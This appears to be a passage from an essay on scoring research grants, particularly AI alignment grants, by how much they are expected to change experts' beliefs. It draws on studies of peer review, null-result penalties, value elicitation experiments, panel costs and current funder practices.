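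The prior matters more than the sample size. If v is 2 instead of 1, the same study scores 4.42 instead of 0.59. Applicants would soon learn to say that nobody knows anything about their question to raise their scores, so the prior should come from a panel, not the application.

### Applicants who think the field is wrong

This calculation assumes that results will come out roughly as the field expects. Many applicants want to run a study because they expect something else. Mikhaeil and Green call such an applicant's belief the *pioneer prior*. The funder mixes it with the consensus prior, giving the applicant a weight w between 0 and 1:

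$$\text{funder's prior} = w \times \text{pioneer prior} + (1-w) \times \text{consensus prior}$$

In their example, the field believes an effect is N(3,1), while the applicant suspects that earlier studies were biased and believes N(0,3). Suppose the new study has a standard error of 1 and the field will update from its own prior. The average squared distance is 0.59, as before, if the field's expectations about the data are right, and 4.84 if the applicant's are. A funder who gives the applicant's expectations a weight of 10% should expect 1.01, nearly as much as from quadrupling the sample of an uncontroversial study.

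This is a good argument for funding small studies by people with unusual views, but the score is easy to exploit because it grows with the square of the disagreement. An applicant whose best guess was 30 units from the field's, instead of three, would score 2.86 with a weight of only 1%. The formula also assumes that the field will move the same fraction of the way towards any result, but real readers would suspect a mistake if the result were very strange. A funder could set the weight by checking whether the applicant has predicted past results better than the panel did, and give newcomers a small fixed weight.

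### Why proposals are more cautious than papers

Most funders ask reviewers which proposals look valuable instead of calculating expected learning, and the answer depends on whose beliefs the reviewers have in mind. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) illustrates this with a study that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the example, 70% of researchers are sure there isn't and 30% are sure there is. Each researcher values the study at 1 if the result changes their mind and at 0 otherwise.

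Reviewers who are asked how much a proposed study of life on Mars would change their own beliefs will score it zero, because everyone expects to be proved right. If they are asked about the whole field instead, they will expect the people who disagree with them to learn something. Those who believe Mars is lifeless then value the study at 0.3, and those who believe it has life value it at 0.7. If 70% of reviewers believe Mars is lifeless, the average is 0.42. The same people could therefore reject the study or fund it depending on the wording of the question.

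Gross and Bergstrom then simulated researchers who each choose the best of 15 possible projects. Applicants proposed questions that nearly everyone thought could go either way when reviewers considered only their own beliefs, but proposed studies that would resolve disputes when reviewers considered the field's beliefs. Researchers who wanted to publish a striking result looked for questions on which they disagreed with most of their peers.

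Suppose an applicant is sure that a monitoring method fails, every reviewer gives that claim 10%, and the study would settle it. The applicant expects the study to move the reviewers from 10% to 100%, a squared shift of 0.81. The reviewers expect a squared shift of only 0.09, because they think there is a 90% chance that they will move from 10% to zero. They would rather fund a study that settles a claim they give 50%, where the expected squared shift is 0.25. If the applicant is right, the reviewers have turned down the study that would have taught them the most.

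Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposals will always be more cautious than the best published work. They cite a survey of scientists who received rapid COVID-19 funding from the Fast Grants programme. In it, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot" if they had steady, unrestricted money, and 44% said they would then pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely.

A funder can reduce this caution by asking reviewers how much the study would change their colleagues' beliefs. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that meeting as a group helps reviewers find out what their colleagues believe. A survey of 20 researchers would also provide this information, without letting the most persuasive reviewer sway the rest. The funder could also reserve some money for prizes, awarded after the results are in, to pay people who were right to disagree. But prizes only help teams that can afford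 to do the work first.

The model assumes that the questions are equally important and that everyone agrees on how likely each result would be under each theory. Alignment researchers often disagree about those likelihoods. If half of them think experiments on small models are irrelevant to advanced AI, a study that looks likely to settle a dispute could leave both sides' beliefs unchanged. Before paying for the study, the funder should ask researchers how confident they would be in each theory after each possible result.

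### The penalty for finding nothing

Reviewers who judge a study before it runs can't mark it down for finding no effect. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) tested how much economists mark down finished studies for this. They showed 480 researchers short descriptions of four studies each, and randomized whether each description reported a large effect or one close to zero, with the same standard error. In one description, $8,000 of student aid raised the share of students who finished a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9.

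Economists thought the null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance, even though the question was the same. Journal editors marked down null results about as much as PhD students did. In a second experiment, 95 PhD students and early-career researchers rated the null results as much less precise, although the standard errors were identical.

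Some of the descriptions also included an average forecast by experts. Chopra and colleagues found that a forecast of a large effect increased the penalty for null results by 6.3 points, whereas it should have reduced the penalty if researchers value surprise. A forecast of almost no effect didn't significantly change the penalty. The difference between the two kinds of forecast could be chance (p = 0.07), but there was no sign that forecasts made null results look better, as DellaVigna and colleagues had hoped they would.

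The belief-change formula would have scored these studies quite differently. In the student aid example, the experts' high forecast was 5.7 points with a standard deviation of 3.2. For a reader whose prior is that forecast, the Wasserstein-2 distance is about 2.7 points for the null result and only 1.2 for the large effect. The reader therefore learns more than twice as much from the null result, which economists thought less publishable.

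The economists were guessing what journals would do, and only 3.4% of those invited took part. But their own ratings of importance also fell, and grant officers may lower their ratings in the same way when they decide whether to renew a grant. A funder should write down how important it thinks a question is before it sees the answer.

### How much is each question worth?

Expected learning doesn't measure how important a question is, so a funder comparing grants on different questions has to add its own weights for importance. Two experiments suggest that people would disagree greatly about these weights.

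In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare the value of 15 pieces of writing, two at a time. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good.) The pieces ranged from a forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. Participants mostly agreed on the order but not on the sizes of the gaps. One participant judged the most valuable piece to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while for another the ratio was about four trillion.

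Participants also contradicted themselves. One participant's step-by-step comparisons implied that one piece was worth 400 times as much as another, but when asked directly, the same person said 33 times.

Each person spent only an hour or two on this, and Sempere thinks more time would have helped. One commenter defended the huge ratios. A famous book might have 100,000 times as many readers as a wiki stub, concern a topic 1,000 times as important and contain 1,000 times as many new ideas, which would make it 100 billion times as valuable. A participant gave a more worrying explanation, saying they had very little intuition about the effects of research unless they had thought deeply about a case. Those effects often depend on something very specific, such as whether a report changed one funder's decision.

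Later that year, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) described an exercise closer to a funder's problem, in which six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants made four years earlier. Five of the researchers used two methods, and in many cases the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. One researcher assigned 71% of the total value to a single grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI.

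After an hour of discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. Wide ranges also overlap easily, and one person's final range for the Oxford grant was 0.1 to 1,000.

Expected learning is most useful for choosing between studies of the same question. If a funder's staff disagree by a factor of 100 about how much two different questions matter, it hardly helps to know that the field would learn twice as much from one study as from the other. People agree more on the order of questions by importance than on how much more one matters than another, which suggests sorting questions into a few levels of importance and comparing expected learning within each level.

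### How applicants would respond

If grants depended on belief change, researchers would adjust their work to get a higher score. They might look for surprising claims, but this wouldn't help if the funder used the expected shift, because the low chance of a surprising result cancels out its size. A study that would settle a claim with a 5% credence has an expected squared shift of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a claim at 50%. But if a team's next grant depends on the shift its last paper caused, the team gains from a startling result even if it is wrong, and has little reason to look for a bug that might have produced it. The funder could avoid this by awarding grants based on the expected shift, and using measured shifts only after someone has rerun the analysis.

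Funding by belief change would also favor fashionable questions. A panel can answer only a limited number of target questions, and its list will tend to contain those people already argue about. If the funder adds up the shifts of everyone in the field, a topic that 500 people follow will score higher than one followed by 20. This is partly reasonable, since more people can use the answer. To limit the effect, the funder can use the average shift instead of the total and let individual researchers add questions without anyone else's approval.

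Questions that the field wrongly considers settled are harder to protect. An application in 2024 to study single neurons might well have scored badly, because many researchers thought they already knew neurons were the wrong thing to look at. The pioneer prior helps only if the funder gives some weight to the dissenter's view.

Replications look like poor value if everyone trusts the first study. After a study with v and s both equal to 1, the field's standard deviation falls to 0.71, and an identical second study has an expected squared distance of only 0.18, less than a third of the first one's. But a replication can be worth as much as the original when readers doubt the original. In the earlier example, a reader moves from 20% to 50% because they think a paper has an even chance of replicating. A decisive replication would then move them to either 80% or 20%, so the paper and the replication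 each have a squared shift of 0.09. A funder estimating a replication's value should therefore use the panel's actual doubts about the paper, which the published standard error leaves out.

Results that are easy to state would have an advantage too. In 20 minutes, a panel member can understand that a detector caught 92% of lies, but can't follow a 60-page argument about how agents form goals. Giving members more time to read would help but cost more. Teams might also split a complicated finding into several simple claims and ask for credit for each one. The funder can prevent this by choosing the target question instead of leaving it to the team.

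### Work that changes something other than beliefs

A panel can only score a project that produces a finding, and many grants don't directly pay for research that would produce one. Only three of the nine grants in Sempere's second experiment were for a particular line of research. The other six paid for training, scholarships, a seminar series or an organisation's general running costs.

Tools and datasets are the easiest of these to include, because they make other studies better. Suppose ten teams are each planning a study with v and s equal to 1, and a new dataset would halve all of their standard errors. Each study's expected squared distance rises from 0.59 to 1.11. The total gain is 5.2, about as much as nine more studies would add without the dataset. The funder still has to guess how many teams will use it.

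Training is harder to judge this way, because nobody can say which beliefs a student's work will change in ten years. A single good hire or new organisation can also matter more than many papers. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with another, which led to a $160 million grant that no belief survey in 2023 would have predicted. It makes more sense to give training its own budget and judge it by what trainees go on to do.

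Theory can take years to affect what anyone believes about a practical question. The UK's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, is paying economists at Yale and MIT to study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. The panel could forecast whether anyone will test a prediction of the theory within three years, but that would measure the theory's popularity more than whether it is right. Knuteson's 2009 formula is better suited to theory, since a paper's score can rise long after it comes out, as it did for Einstein's. Funders could use the formula to award prizes, but the score comes too late to help them choose grants.

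Some projects change what people do without changing what they think. For example, everyone might already agree that AI companies should keep records of what their agents do, but only a few companies keep them. A team that writes free record-keeping software could change the whole industry's behaviour without changing anyone's credences. A second survey could ask panel members what they plan to do differently, which would catch some of these effects.

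A deeper objection is that the field may be learning the wrong things. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes research that visibly works from research that other good researchers approve of, and argues that the first kind of evidence isn't available for aligning superintelligent AI. Surveying researchers' beliefs doesn't solve this problem, because a panel can appear to learn a great deal while its members lead each other further from the truth. The best reply is that funders already rely on expert approval, and dated credences at least let them find out later which experts were wrong, though only on questions that eventually get an answer.

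### What a panel costs

A 20-person panel takes about seven hours of researchers' time per paper. If writing the questions and running the survey takes another 20 hours, and everyone's time costs $100 an hour, the total is about $2,700. The organiser's 20 hours are the least certain part of this estimate. Sempere's second experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, but it asked a single question about all nine grants.

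Four people worked full-time for over a year on the $1.9 million biology trial. Its panel of forecasters gave 142 sets of answers across two surveys. If each set took an hour, their time would cost about $14,000. The benchmarks that Righetti compares with the trial cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

For alignment grants, AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs the fund.)

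| Research | Cost of the research | A $2,700 panel as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Alignment Project grant | £50,000 | About 4% |
| Largest Alignment Project grant | £1 million | About 0.2% |
| Biology trial | $1.9 million | About 0.14% |

Forecasting projects can cost much less or much more than this. GiveWell (2024), which recommends charities to donors, announced $2,250 in prizes for public forecasts about its grants and research. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* records a $121,124 contract for a tournament on AI progress.

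Researchers' time is a bigger obstacle than money. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted for the final stage. Surveying 20 people about every application would take over 5,000 hours, but surveying them about only the shortlist would take about 700. The fund gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals, and a panel could complete the survey during that time.

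The panels would cost about $160,000 for the 60 funded projects, less than half a percent of the programme's £27 million in funding. They would pay for themselves if they improved the value of the research by even 1%, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would improve it that much.

### What funders do now

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety, already collects forecasts from its staff. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that staff who recommend a grant can add predictions with a probability and a deadline. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and been scored true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

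Most of Prieto's examples are about the grant rather than the research question, such as whether an organisation will hire more staff or win a renewal. The closest to a judgment of research is a prediction, given a 75% chance, that a trusted expert will consider the work "very good" after two years. The outcome would show whether the expert liked the work, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Staff usually spend seconds or minutes on a prediction, and the person who made it typically decides whether it came true.

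Coefficient Giving closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for people who want to train with the funder's technical team, describes a different way of choosing research, in which staff write assessments of a topic's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. A grantmaker there writes in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that most of the job is getting better proposals, by describing the research the funder wants or pitching ideas to promising people. Expected learning may be more useful for seeking proposals than for ranking finished applications, because the funder can pick a question first and then ask for studies that would change beliefs about it.

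The Alignment Project judges applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and whether the team can deliver. Outside experts and a moderation board review the full proposals. According to AISI's *How to apply*, funded teams report on milestones to get paid and submit a final report, which staff check against the agreed outcomes. The published process has no step for asking people what they believed before and after the research. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

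Manifund, which gives individuals a budget to pass on to AI safety projects, cites the results of its early grants and argues that a few big successes can justify the whole programme. That may be true, but the successes alone don't show what the other grants achieved.

GiveWell comes closer to the method, though it works mostly on global health. Its researchers forecast the outcomes of studies they recommend funding, such as whether new data on the use of chlorinated water will match their expectations, and publish forecasts on its grant pages. These forecasts are dated priors on result questions. To follow the full method, GiveWell would only need to add a target question and ask it before the study and again after the data are in.

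Coefficient Giving could do this almost as easily. Its form already has a table for predictions, so it could add a row for a credence in the main claim the research is meant to test, and ask for that credence again on the renewal form. The person who recommended the grant has a reason to report learning a lot from it, so a colleague with no part in the decision should also answer both times.
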